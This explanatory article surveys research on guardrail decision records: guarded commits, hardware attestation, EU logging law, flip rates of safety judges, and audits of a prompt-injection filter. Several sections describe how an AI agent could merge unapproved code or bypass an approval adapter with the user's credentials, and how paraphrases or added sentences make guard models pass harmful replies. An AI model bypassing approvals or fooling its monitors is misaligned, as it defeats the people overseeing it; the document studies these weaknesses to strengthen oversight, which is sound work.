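An audit trail can show afterward that an agent acted without permission, but by then it may be too late to undo the damage. Bindschaedler and colleagues designed guarded commits to check the approval record before an agent takes an action that is hard to reverse, such as publishing an article or merging its code into a company's main program.

In many systems, a person approves the code in one place while the agent holds the password for merging it in another, so the agent can merge code that nobody has approved. A log entry that records Alice's approval doesn't help much, because it may not show which version of the code she read. A guarded commit moves the password from the agent to a separate program, the adapter. The adapter merges the code only if it finds a matching approval in a log that nobody can rewrite.

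The adapter checks four conditions. The steps leading to the merge must include the right kind of approval. That approval must have been given under the policy version fixed when the process began. The code must have the same hash as the code the approver accepted, so the adapter refuses the merge if the agent adds a line after Alice approves. Finally, an approval that came from an earlier decision or an automatic rule must pass extra checks.

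Because of those extra checks, a reused approval covers much less than a coding agent's "don't ask again" button. For code, the adapter accepts an earlier approval only if the project, policy, test results and proposed change all match, and the original approver still has the necessary authority. The system then writes a new record that points to the original decision, so an auditor can count how many merges rely on it.

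Each approval record includes a snapshot of the evidence that the reviewer saw and the version of the software that displayed it. An auditor could look at the same screen and judge whether a careful person would have spotted a danger. This would have been useful for the approval prompts that showed a command but not its effects. The snapshot leaves out anything the reviewer learned elsewhere, such as from a phone call to a colleague.

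Bindschaedler and colleagues used 999 artificial plans to test the part of the system that checks where approvals are required. It accepted all the sound plans and rejected all those with a missing, wrong or incomplete approval step. They also replayed 271,035 recorded decisions but haven't compared the design with an approval system in everyday use.

The main practical obstacle is the agent's access to credentials. According to Bindschaedler and colleagues, coding tools such as Claude Code and Cursor typically run commands with the user's own credentials within reach, so an agent could bypass the adapter. Even where the adapter can't be bypassed, the record shows only that someone with the right authority approved this code under this policy. It doesn't show how carefully they reviewed the code, so clicking "approve" after two seconds creates as valid a record as reading every line first.

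### Proving that a guardrail ran

Guarded commits protect a company that runs its own agent. But when someone uses another company's agent, that company may advertise a guardrail that it has switched off. Its logs may not settle the question, because the company wrote them. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) offers these users a method called attestation, in which the hardware provides the evidence.

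The developer runs the guardrail and the agent inside a protected part of a computer that the computer's owner can't tamper with unnoticed. As the guardrail loads, the hardware calculates a hash of its code. The developer then adds the agent, whose instructions can stay secret. When the agent answers a question, the hardware signs a certificate that contains the hash of the guardrail's code and a hash of the question and answer.

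The user checks three things. The signature must come from the hardware's maker or the cloud provider. The program's hash must match the one the user computes from the guardrail's published code. The hash of the question and answer must match what the user sent and received. If all three checks pass, the published program handled this exchange. The user has to trust the company behind the hardware, but not the developer.

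Jin and colleagues tested their system by changing a line of the guardrail's code, a byte of the certificate or the agent's answer. The checks caught all ten changes to the code, all 100 to the certificate and all 100 to the answer. Running in the protected area made the guardrail and the agent 25% to 38% slower, and each certificate took another tenth of a second. The server cost about 19 cents an hour, compared with one cent for an ordinary server that could run the same agent.

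The guardrail's verdicts can still be wrong. In the same experiments, the guardrail Llama Guard 3 caught only 54% of unsafe content, and only 59% of its "unsafe" flags were correct. A user could therefore receive a harmful answer with a valid certificate. Jin and colleagues say nobody should advertise their method as proof of safety.

The certificate may also cover less than a user would assume. In these experiments, the protected program sent text to Llama Guard through an outside service, so the hardware's certificate covered the program that requested the verdict but not the model that produced it. An agent that can run commands inside the protected area might also bypass the guardrail. Jin and colleagues suggest letting developers add only written instructions to that area, not executable code.

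### What records cost

This method requires the guardrail's code to be public, so a dishonest developer can study the code and practise until harmful answers get past the guardrail. Ordinary decision records can also help people evade a guardrail. A person who learns that a blocked message scored 0.91 against a threshold of 0.80 can reword it and check whether the score falls. Operators can limit this risk by showing different groups different parts of the record. The shop could tell its customer that it masked an account number, let reviewers see the rule and the score, and keep the history of thresholds for auditors.

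Storage costs matter mainly if the operator keeps full texts. PayPal's gateway handles roughly 200 billion tokens, or fragments of words, each day. At about four characters per token, that is 800 gigabytes a day and 146 terabytes over six months. If the gateway handled five million requests a day and wrote a one-kilobyte record for each, six months of records would take up less than one terabyte. These figures ignore compression and backup copies. Leaving out the text also protects customers' privacy, but then nobody can rerun the guardrail on the original message to check whether the verdict is the same. Ojewale and colleagues suggest keeping hashes and short summaries in the main trail, with links to fuller logs that fewer people can open.

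Decision records contain information about reviewers as well as guardrails. If each entry has the reviewer's name and a time, a manager can calculate how long each reviewer spends on a case and how often they override the guardrail. The manager could use those figures to identify someone who approves everything unread, but could also penalise a good reviewer, since the figures don't show whether decisions were right. Reviewers who know their manager counts overrides have a reason to make fewer of them. Ojewale and colleagues warn against using logs to justify surveillance of workers, and they want the trail to record who has viewed it.

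### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires some of these records, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. According to National Law Review, these include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The logging rules probably don't cover the guardrail on a shop's refund chatbot, but they could well cover the verdicts of a guardrail in software that screens job applicants.

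According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and major changes to the system, and monitor how it works in use. The article doesn't mention hash chains or any other protection against tampering. It also leaves the contents mostly open, and aai-institute notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record. The article is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, where logs must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. A company's log could therefore comply without several fields of the worked record, such as the threshold or any exception used.

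Article 19, which activeMind.legal reproduces, requires companies that provide high-risk systems to keep any logs under their control for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for organisations that use these systems, which the Act calls deployers. Other laws, especially those on personal data, can change the period. An applicant who learns after seven months that software may have rejected her unfairly could find that the logs have been deleted.

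Article 26 also requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Employers must tell workers before using a high-risk system in their workplace. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires these systems to be designed so that overseers can understand their limits, interpret their output, override them, stop them and stay aware of automation bias.

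Making reviewers aware of automation bias may not do much to reduce it. The students in Skitka's flight experiment had heard that their computer aid could be wrong, and they still followed most of its false instructions. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier examine another difficulty, which is that providers and deployers share responsibility for automation bias unevenly. The provider has to make it possible for overseers to be aware of the bias, but the deployer decides how many cases they review in an hour.

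None of these four articles applies yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect in July 2026, postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk systems used for listed purposes such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to those that fall under EU product-safety law, such as AI in medical devices. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. However, providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed.

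The same regulation affects some guardrails sooner. Since 2 December 2026, it has banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems intended to produce such material, and systems that foreseeably produce it and lack reasonable safeguards. Under the regulation, safeguards should "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the risk, and "runtime prompt guardrails" are one example. The regulation doesn't prescribe a log, but without records of what a guardrail blocked and missed, a provider would find it hard to show that the guardrail meets this standard.

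Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, has applied in full since February 2024. Its Article 17 normally requires a service that hosts users' content to send the user a clear and specific statement of reasons when it removes a post, makes a post less visible or suspends an account. The service must state the facts behind the decision, the law or its own rule that it relied on, whether automated tools played a part, and how to challenge the decision. This covers a guardrail that removes a social network post, but perhaps not one that blocks a question to a chatbot, since the article concerns hosted content. A record like the one for the masked account number would supply the rule and show that the decision was automatic. The service would still have to set out the facts in words that the user could understand and dispute.

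## Tests of whether guardrails repeat their verdicts

An auditor with a full decision record can run the recorded message through the same guardrail again. If the verdict changes, someone may have tampered with the record, or the guardrail may give different verdicts on the same message. The auditor needs to know how often the guardrail's verdicts vary before accusing anyone of tampering.

If a guardrail blocks a pharmacist's question about a lethal dose and gives the reason that the question mentions suicide, an auditor can run four checks. She can submit the same question again to see whether the verdict is the same. She can ask the question in other words. If the guardrail is a language model that reads a written policy, she can reword the policy without changing what it forbids. She can also read the question to see whether it mentions suicide. A guardrail can pass some of these checks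 and fail others.

### Counting flips

The flip rate measures how often a verdict changes when someone changes something that should not matter:

flip rate = cases whose verdict changed ÷ cases tested.

If an operator runs 200 questions through a guardrail twice without changing anything and 8 verdicts differ, the flip rate is 4%. If she then rewords all 200 questions and 18 verdicts differ from the originals, the flip rate is 9%. Some of those 18 would probably have flipped anyway, so the rewording accounts for only about 5 percentage points. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, call this difference the excess flip rate. Without the subtraction, a guardrail can seem more sensitive to rewording than it is. One model they tested, GPT-5.4-mini, changed 7% to 9% of its verdicts when they reworded the policy, but it also changed 6.8% when they reworded nothing.

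Some researchers count a case as flipped if any of several attempts changes the verdict, so the flip rate rises with the number of attempts. If each rewording had an independent 5% chance of flipping the verdict, about 40% of cases would flip at least once in ten rewordings. A low flip rate also doesn't show that the verdicts are correct, because a guardrail that blocks everything never flips.

### Why a model at temperature zero can still vary

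A language model writes one token at a time, scoring every possible next token and usually picking one partly at random. The temperature setting controls how random the choice is, and a number called the seed fixes the random draws. The same text often produces different answers even at temperature zero, where the model always takes the highest-scoring token and should therefore give the same answer each time.

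Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from an AI company, traces the problem to rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, then loses the second 4 in the same way. If it starts with 4 + 4, it then adds 8 to 1,000 and rounds 1,008 up to 1,010. Real chips keep more digits and make much smaller errors, but when "safe" and "unsafe" have almost the same score, a tiny error can determine which scores higher.

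According to Thinking Machines, the order varies when a language model writes an answer because the size of the batch changes, not because a chip's parallel processors finish at unpredictable times, as many engineers thought. A server handles requests from many users in batches, and its software splits up long sums differently depending on the batch size. Each processor can add up a whole row of numbers by itself when the batch is large, but several processors share a row and combine their subtotals when it is small. The same batch gives the same results every time, but the requests in it keep changing. The verdict on the pharmacist's question can therefore depend on how many other people were using the service at that moment, which her hospital cannot record if another company runs the server.

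Weng and colleagues ran identical cases through four small commercial models at temperature zero and found that between 0.7% and 6.8% of pairs of verdicts disagreed. At the higher rate, an auditor who reran 10,000 unaltered records would find about 680 mismatches. Ordinary traffic would probably produce fewer mismatches, because the test deliberately included many ambiguous cases.

The length of the output probably also affects whether a guardrail repeats its verdict. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) compared answers that a model wrote with and without other requests in the batch. The answers often matched for hundreds of tokens, but diverged quickly after the first difference. A guardrail that writes out its reasoning before the verdict therefore has many more chances to diverge than one that outputs a single word.

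Rounding is only one source of variation. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) also lists retrieved documents, retries after a timeout, and live databases. Fixing the seed can't stop a web page from changing, so a rerun has to use the recorded page.

### What identical reruns cost

The programs that do these sums on the chip are called kernels. Thinking Machines wrote batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. In its test, 1,000 runs of one prompt at temperature zero produced 80 different answers with ordinary kernels and one with the new ones.

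These kernels are slower because they can't adapt their method to the batch. Gond and colleagues found that a server using them produced 24% to 36% less text per second. All the requests in a batch share the same kernels, so one request that needs a repeatable answer slows down the rest. In one test with eleven requests, output fell from 931 tokens a second to 415 when one of them needed a repeatable answer.

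LLM-42, the alternative Gond and colleagues propose, produced 911 tokens a second in the same situation. It generates tokens the fast way, then replays them in blocks of a fixed size so the sums always happen in the same order. The system keeps the tokens that match the replay. At the first mismatch, it takes the replay's token, discards everything after it and continues from there. Only requests that need a repeatable answer go through the replay.

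*CORUN* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the batch at a constant size while the model generates text, filling any empty places with dummy tokens. It processes each new prompt separately, so other prompts can't affect it. The system produced 15% to 324% more text per second than batch-invariant kernels. But the dummy tokens waste computation when few people are using the service, and with one active request and a large enough batch size, CORUN was slower than those kernels.

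The two teams disagree about how fast LLM-42 is when every request needs a repeatable answer. Gond and colleagues found it faster than batch-invariant kernels in all but one of their tests, while Zhao and colleagues, using different models and workloads, found it slower than both the kernels and their own system. The disagreement matters for a guardrail because the original verdict has to come from the repeatable process too, so the operator can't wait for a complaint before using it. If any verdict might be disputed, every check has to use that process and accept any slowdown.

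Zhao and colleagues' guarantee of repeatability holds only for the same hardware, software and number format. An auditor who reruns a case after the company has replaced its servers could get a different verdict.

### Refusals across 20 settings

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) gave 876 harmful prompts to four AI models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every prompt 20 times, using five seeds at each of four temperatures from 0 to 1. Another model labelled each answer as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. For Llama 3.1 8B, 32% of the prompts got at least two different labels.

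The test examined models deciding whether to answer, not guardrails checking them. The 32% is the highest of several possible figures. When a different model labelled the same Llama answers, the rate was 27.3%. Across all four models it ranged from 18% to 28%, averaging 24.9%. Counting partial answers as refusals lowered the average to 11.4%. A guardrail operator would also have little reason to use a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0, about 5% to 12% of prompts got different labels across the five runs.

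Some of those flips occurred because the model that assigned the labels sometimes gave different labels to answers with identical text. This explains at least 9 of the 81 flips for one model at temperature zero. Researchers who use a language model to measure consistency also need to check how consistent that model is.

The instability was concentrated in certain subjects. Larsen called a prompt unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 answers got the same label. Of 112 copyright requests, 89% were unstable, compared with none of 15 requests about self-harm. Models' answers may vary more when it is unclear what counts as harm. If the same is true of guardrails, the verdicts that change on a rerun will often be ones that people would also disagree about.

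### Rewording the text under review

Guard models are language models trained to classify text as safe or unsafe. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) tested six of them on chatbot replies and on paraphrases of those replies written by another model. Each guard model gave every version a safety score from 0 to 1, with 0.5 separating safe from unsafe. A reply counted as flipped if at least one of its paraphrases scored on the other side of 0.5.

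| Original safety score | Replies that flipped, lowest to highest of the six models |
|---|---|
| 0.75 to 1 (confidently safe) | 0.06% to 0.8% |
| Between 0.25 and 0.75 (ambiguous) | 24% to 83% |
| 0 to 0.25 (confidently unsafe) | 36% to 75% |

The last row shows that blocks far from the threshold were often as fragile as the ambiguous ones, so the score in a decision record may mislead a reviewer who uses it to judge how close a decision was. The exact rates are less certain, because several are round numbers such as 50% and 75%, which suggests that few replies fell into this group. The model that wrote the paraphrases also checked whether they kept the original meaning, and it may have passed some that didn't.

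Pinneri and Louizos then trained the guard models to give every paraphrase of a reply a similar score. This cut the average flip rate by 45% to 81%, and accuracy on a separate test rose for five of the six models. When they instead trained the models towards the average score of the paraphrases, flips also fell sharply, but accuracy fell too, and the models apparently flipped less because they had started to rate more replies as safe. After training with the first method, the larger Granite Guardian model flipped its verdict on 26.9% of confidently safe replies in styles that were not in the training data, such as legal jargon and pirate talk, up from 18.9% before.

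Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Style Over Substance*, took 300 harmful replies and 300 refusals and, instead of paraphrasing them, added a fixed sentence or short passage before or after each one. Some of the nine additions were meant to make a harmful reply sound safe, and others to make a refusal sound dangerous. The eight judges were a keyword rule, two guard models and five set-ups in which a general-purpose model followed written grading instructions. The table gives each judge's flip rate for the addition that affected it most, counting only replies it had originally classified correctly.

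| Judge | Highest flip rate | Replies with differing verdicts in three identical runs |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword rule | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, general instructions | 19.9% | 0.5% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12.3% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 3.5% | 4.8% |
| Qwen-Plus | 2.7% | 0.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini, instructions to grade only content | 2.3% | 0.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.8% | 1.0% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 1.2% | 1.5% |

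Llama Guard 4 was very consistent on reruns but still easy to mislead. One addition led it to pass 12.3% of the harmful replies it had previously caught, and nearly all of those verdicts were the same on all three repeats, so an auditor who reran them would usually get the same mistake. Zhou and colleagues found that taking the majority of three verdicts from GPT-4o-mini lowered its worst flip rate only from 19.9% to 18.2%. Telling the model to ignore tone and grade only the content cut the rate for the same addition to 1.7%.

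People checked 100 of the flips and found that 90 were errors by the judge and ten were errors in the benchmark's labels. The keyword rule was involved in 51 of the 100, so the check is weaker evidence about language models than the total suggests. But the checkers confirmed all 44 cases in which a judge had passed a harmful reply because of an addition. One of the two checkers was an author of the study, and the other saw only 40 items.

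Most additions had little effect on most judges. The additions with the largest effects also made a new claim, such as a false statement about the setting. Additions that changed only the tone flipped 2.1% of GPT-4o-mini's correct verdicts and 1.7% of Llama Guard 4's.

### Rewording the policy

A company may reword its safety policy to make it easier to read, without meaning to change what it allows. Weng and colleagues tested whether such rewording affects the verdicts of language-model judges, which read a policy and a record of what an AI agent did. They reordered clauses, swapped words for synonyms of equal force, or moved exceptions to the front. Three people checked that each rewrite kept the policy's scope, exceptions, burden of proof and other essentials.

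The excess flip rate across these rewrites was 1.1% for GPT-5.4-mini, 3.5% for DeepSeek-V3.2, 3.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 7.6% for Gemini 3 Flash. Only GPT-5.4-mini's rate could plausibly have been due to chance. Moving the exceptions had the largest effect on DeepSeek, flipping 9.1% of verdicts beyond its normal variation.

A judge could pass this test by ignoring the policy, so Weng and colleagues also replaced a strict policy with a lenient one. This flipped between 32% and 71% of verdicts, almost all from unsafe to safe, as it should. On every judge, the lenient policy had several times the effect of any cosmetic rewrite, which seems to contradict their conclusion that judges respond with "comparable strength" to real and cosmetic changes.

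Weng and colleagues call a flip unreasonable if it occurs on a clear case when the policy has been reworded but means the same thing. Between 18% and 43% of flips were unreasonable by this definition. The researchers treat these figures as upper bounds because some rewrites move an exception, which may make it more prominent. Without those rewrites, the range is 15.1% to 34.4%. In the main sample for this analysis, half the cases were clear and three of the five kinds of rewrite kept the policy's meaning, so about 30% of randomly scattered flips would count as unreasonable. Claude's figure was 31% and Gemini's 29%, so their flips were hardly concentrated on the difficult cases.

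GPT-5.6-sol, a larger and more capable model, also had 31% unreasonable flips. But it flipped no more often under reworded policies than on identical reruns, so the rewording may not have caused its flips. If other large models behave the same way, an operator could largely solve the problem of sensitivity to policy wording by paying for a better judge, though verdicts would still vary between identical reruns.

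Adding irrelevant details to the policy text, such as version numbers and notes from a review committee, flipped 2.5% to 10.5% of verdicts, mostly from safe to unsafe. Part of this is normal variation, but operators would still be wise to keep the version number in the decision record and out of the text that the guardrail reads. They would also benefit from testing their own policies, because the ranking of the judges changed when Weng and colleagues tried a different policy. GPT-5.4-mini went from the smallest excess flip rate among the four small models to the largest.

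### When the verdict is stable and the reason is false

For *The Stability Trap*, Shergadwala (2026) had four language models check whether computer-generated performance reviews and career statements followed their instructions. Each model answered questions such as whether a review had at most 200 words, and justified every answer. The models judged each text 90 times at temperature zero, and their verdicts agreed more than 99% of the time.

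The justifications were much less consistent. On the 200-word limit, the most common word count appeared in about 19% of the justifications for a given review. A review has one correct word count, so roughly four out of five justifications must have given a wrong one, assuming Shergadwala's software extracted the numbers properly. The verdicts could still have been right, since a model that puts a 150-word review at 140 words in one run and 165 in the next will correctly pass it both times. But it has not counted the words, and it could easily be wrong about a 205-word review.

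A model's reasons can vary between runs and still be true. When the question was whether a career statement sounded action-oriented, the most common justification appeared only 35% of the time, partly because the models cited different words as evidence, several of which could have been good examples. A model could also give the same wrong word count every time, so the only way to check a reason is to compare it with the text. A reviewer who sees a single confident justification can't tell that the next run would have produced a different number.

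Shergadwala recommends using ordinary code for anything a program can verify, such as word counts and exact phrases, and saving language models for questions of meaning.

### Rules, classifiers and judges compared

The table compares fixed rules, small classifiers such as Llama Guard, and language-model judges that read a written policy.

| Check | Fixed rules | Small classifiers | Language-model judges |
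|---|---|---|---|
| Same input again | Same verdict as long as the rule and the software stay the same | Llama Guard 4 rarely changed its verdict (0.3%) | 0.5% to 6.8% of verdicts changed |
| Reworded input | Can fail completely if the new words match or avoid a pattern | Paraphrases often flipped confident "unsafe" verdicts | Worst flip rates from 1.2% to 19.9%, depending on the model and its instructions |
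| Reworded policy | No effect until someone edits the rule | Usually no effect, because training has fixed the policy | 1.1% to 7.6% excess flips for four small models, none for one large model |
| Stated reason | Names the rule that matched, which is accurate but may be beside the point | Usually just a category or a score | A written explanation that may be false |

Fixed rules do best on three of the four checks, but mainly because they use so little information. The keyword rule in Zhou and colleagues' test never changed its verdict on a rerun, but adding one sentence made it mark as unsafe all 287 refusals it had previously classified correctly. Fixed rules also can't enforce a policy that depends on meaning, such as a ban on threats. The shop's refund chatbot could use code to find account numbers and a language model to decide whether a message threatens the staff.

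For checks done by the language model, the operator could run each one three times and send split verdicts to a reviewer. This triples the computation, but it identifies cases where the guardrail is about equally likely to give either verdict. It would have missed most of Llama Guard 4's mistakes, which were the same on every run. To find those, the operator has to reword test cases with known answers.

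## Audits that read guardrail and moderation records

If an operator has stored every decision, an auditor can find faults in a guardrail without running it again. She can sort the records by time, outcome or stated reason and look for patterns. Researchers have done this with a guardrail's test results, old approval decisions and hundreds of millions of moderation decisions by social media platforms.

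### One filter, two false-positive rates

CASCADE is a filter against prompt injection, which is text written to make an AI system ignore its instructions. It can allow a text, block it or refer it to a person. In *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) audited CASCADE, their own system, by reviewing its stored decisions on 3,479 attacks and 1,521 harmless texts, 5,000 in total.

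In its main configuration, CASCADE passes each text through a set of rules, compares it with known examples and combines the results into a decision. This pipeline allowed 1,525 texts, referred 3,424 and blocked 51. Its error rates depend on whether a referral counts as a flag.

| | Referrals and blocks count | Only blocks count |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks flagged | 3,297 (94.77%) | 28 (0.80%) |
| Harmless texts flagged | 178 (11.70%) | 23 (1.51%) |

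The 94.77% and the 1.51% come from different columns, and no single filter achieved both. The pipeline also sent 68.5% of all texts to a person, which neither column shows. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş think that rate would rule the pipeline out for most uses.

That share is high partly because 70% of the test texts were attacks. The pipeline referred 94% of the attacks but only about 10% of the harmless texts. If one request in 1,000 were an attack, the pipeline would refer about 10% of traffic, and fewer than one referral in 100 would be an attack.

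### Which fields exposed the faults

According to its documentation, CASCADE blocks any text whose score reaches a threshold. Each record includes the reason for the decision and the text's position in the run. These two fields showed that the rule had worked only at the start, producing 24 blocks in the first 48 texts and none in the remaining 4,952.

The test set contained many duplicates, which confirmed the problem. The pipeline had blocked twelve attacks early in the run but only referred the identical texts when they came up later. The reason wasn't clear from the records, because they didn't include the threshold applied to each text. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş found the cause in the code. A component that adjusts the thresholds supplies different values during a warm-up period, which lasts 50 requests by default.

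For the other 27 blocks, the pipeline gave the same reason it gave for every text it allowed, that the score was too low even for a referral. Of those 27 texts, 24 had a word such as "password" or "token" in their first 100 characters, and none of the allowed texts did. CASCADE has an output guard that looks for such words in an AI system's answers, to stop it leaking credentials. The test included no answers, so the pipeline had given the guard the beginning of each input instead. The guard blocked 23 harmless texts, including a question about how to reset a forgotten password, and these blocks account for the entire 1.51% false-positive rate.

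The pipeline also logged what its rules had decided before the later stages acted. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş assumed that the pipeline contained the same rule engine they had tested separately. But the separate engine flagged 2,216 texts, while the pipeline's rules flagged 3,707, and the two gave the same risk score to only 1,293 texts.

This changed their view of the later stages, which had looked like good detectors because the pipeline caught 1,173 more attacks than the separate engine. The pipeline's own rules flagged most of those attacks, along with 801 of the 1,521 harmless texts. The later stages caught some further attacks, but they mainly cut the number of harmless texts flagged, from 801 to 178.

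Even the threshold for a referral was uncertain, because the code contained four candidates. The logged scores pointed to 0.36, although the software's installation files set it to 0.42. CASCADE moves some scores to exactly 0.05 below the threshold and others to exactly 0.02 below it, and the log had 158 records at 0.31 and 88 at 0.34. The auditors still couldn't check individual referrals, because the pipeline decides on a combined score and had logged only one component of it.

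### What the audit corrected

The first version of the paper presented the separate rule engine's results as those of the whole system and ranked CASCADE against its rivals. For the second version, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş reran the system and withdrew the ranking. They still wrote that the output guard had raised no record, and they treated their configurations as one system with parts added step by step. They corrected both errors only after comparing the records.

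The audit also exposed a weakness in the test. About two thirds of the texts consisted of a fixed template wrapped around another text, usually one already in the set. Four templates appeared only around attacks and one only around harmless texts. A rule that checked only for the attack templates would catch 72.84% of attacks with no false alarms, while the separate rule engine, with 93 patterns, caught 61.05%. On texts without templates or duplicates, the pipeline caught 85.84% of attacks and flagged 21.13% of harmless texts, much worse than its headline figures.

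In another configuration, a language model gave a second opinion on 1,628 of the referrals. The figures in the table's first column did not change, but the records show that the model turned 1,492 referrals into blocks, 49 of them on harmless texts, and cut the review queue from 68.5% of texts to 38.6%. The model also classified 90 referred texts as harmless, but the pipeline kept them all in the queue. Releasing them would have spared reviewers 57 false alarms but let 33 attacks through.

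Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş developed CASCADE on the same 5,000 texts, so even the corrected rates are probably optimistic. The faults they found don't depend on how typical the texts are. They also published the records, so outsiders can repeat most of the audit.

### Replaying old approvals

Operators can also use stored decisions to estimate what a new rule would have done. Bindschaedler and colleagues, who designed guarded commits to make risky actions wait for a matching approval, tried this on 271,035 public records of past human decisions. The records covered code changes proposed by AI agents, machine translations of Wikipedia articles and an AI system's suggestions to writers.

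They simulated two ways of saving reviewers work. One reused an earlier decision when an identical case came up, and the other added automatic rules that let certain cases skip review. The table shows how many reviews each would have saved and, in brackets, how many of all decisions would have differed from the reviewer's.

| Records | Number | Reuse only | Reuse and rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code changes | 33,056 | 0.9% (0.04%) | 8.5% (0.1%) |
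| Translations | 236,532 | 16.8% (5.3%) | 25.0% (10.6%) |
| Writing suggestions | 1,447 | 72.0% (27.6%) | No rule tested |

The rule for code let documentation changes skip review and added almost no disagreement. The rule for translations let short, low-risk passages skip review if they passed automatic checks of terminology and structure. It saved another 8.21% of reviews but added disagreement in 5.20% of all cases. People had therefore changed about 63% of the passages that this rule would have published unread.

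Bindschaedler and colleagues could trace the added disagreement to this rule because each simulated record names the rule or earlier decision behind it. This case was easy because only one rule covered translations, and comparing the two columns gives the same answer. The records would be more useful to an operator who had twenty rules and needed to know which one to switch off.

A disagreement may not be a mistake, because translators also edit correct sentences to make them read better. The researchers searched 25,004 disagreements for typical patterns, such as smoother wording or a different word order, but could classify only 13.8% of them.

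The replay could not cover the roughly 8% of translations that had no stored final text. Where the content survived, replaying the record always reproduced its hash, but this only confirms that the stored content is intact. None of the public records included proof that the reviewer had the authority to decide, so the researchers made up credentials to test that part of their software. A replay also can't show what a reviewer would have decided if she had seen the evidence in a different form.

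### Europe's public moderation records

The Digital Services Act requires online platforms to send users statements of reasons for moderation decisions and to submit those statements, without personal data, to a public database run by the European Commission. The database listed more than 4.7 billion statements in November 2026. Researchers can use it to check whether the statements are consistent and informative, but not whether a decision was right, because it leaves out the posts themselves.

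*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compares 630 million database statements from the second half of 2025 with the summary reports that the same eight platforms published for those months. YouTube reported taking 29.95 million actions on its own initiative against users' content for breaking its terms, but the database has only 0.17 million. Snapchat reported 2,961 actions prompted by notices of illegal content, while the database has about 1.76 million.

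The automation field was no more reliable, so readers could not use it to tell whether a person had reviewed a particular post. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation but marked no statements as fully automated. X marked nearly all of its statements as involving no automation, yet the same statements showed X acting on the day the content appeared, a combination that Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible.

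Trujillo and colleagues can't tell from the data whether the platforms made errors or define "automated" differently in the two places. Comparing the two sources also can't reveal an action that a platform left out of both.

Many of the reasons are vague. Platforms have to choose a category for each decision, and one is a catch-all for content outside the "scope of platform service". *When Transparency Falls Short* (Tessa, Shahi and colleagues, 2026) found that platforms' average use of this category fell only slightly, from 42.68% in the database's first 100 days to 41.04% in a similar period about a year later. On one day in May 2024, TikTok also submitted more than 12,000 statements in which the moderation date was earlier than the post's publication date. These were only about 0.1% of that day's statements, but comparing the two dates would have caught them all.

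Tessa and colleagues tried to find out whether platforms moderated differently around the 2024 European elections, but vague entries mostly prevented this. LinkedIn was an exception, because in September 2024 it acted on a wave of comments and labelled them with the specific category for harm to public debate or elections. This let the researchers link the wave to election misinformation posted about 45 days earlier.

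The form may be part of the problem. Ranucci, Leijten and Graus (2026), in *Towards More Granular Reasoning*, point out that the catch-all category has subcategories for nudity, age restrictions and prohibited goods, which overlap with more specific categories. A platform that removes a prohibited product can therefore correctly choose either category. If a guardrail's record form had the same flaw, two careful reviewers could file the same case under different categories.

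Free text often doesn't make up for a vague category. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) examined one statement from each of 25 platforms and found that 18 had no free text explaining why the item broke the rule. One of the better statements explained that a browser extension had asked for two named permissions it didn't use, which its developer could check and fix. In another platform's statement, the required field for the facts of the case contained only the word "VIDE", French for "empty". The sample is tiny, and a language model coded the statements, though Brandes checked the coding. Users may also have received fuller explanations than the public database contains.

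### How often appeals reverse a decision

Appeals add a second look at the case, which the database lacks. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed. The blog post *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* calculates a reversal rate of 39.1% for the second half of 2025 from platforms' own reports. The rates range from 9.6% at YouTube to 93.5% at the online shop SHEIN. Differences in accuracy may explain part of this range, but some platforms may also restore content more readily, or attract stronger appeals.

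These figures are not error rates for moderation as a whole, because people choose which decisions to appeal. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, show that reversals can still set a minimum:

share of removals that were wrong ≥ (1 − *e*) × reversals ÷ removals,

where *e* is the share of reversals that did not correct a real mistake, such as posts restored out of goodwill. Suppose a platform removes a million posts, reverses 47,000 of those removals on appeal, and has promised that at most 3% of removals will be wrong. If every reversal corrected a mistake, at least 4.7% were wrong, so it broke its promise. That conclusion holds unless more than 36.2% of the reversals did not correct real mistakes.

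The reversals must concern the same removals, and the second reviewer must have judged the same evidence under the same rules. A low number of reversals proves nothing, since many people with a good case never appeal. Agarwal and colleagues, who work at Meta, haven't tested the method on real data. A guardrail operator could use the method by counting the blocks that reviewers release as mistaken.

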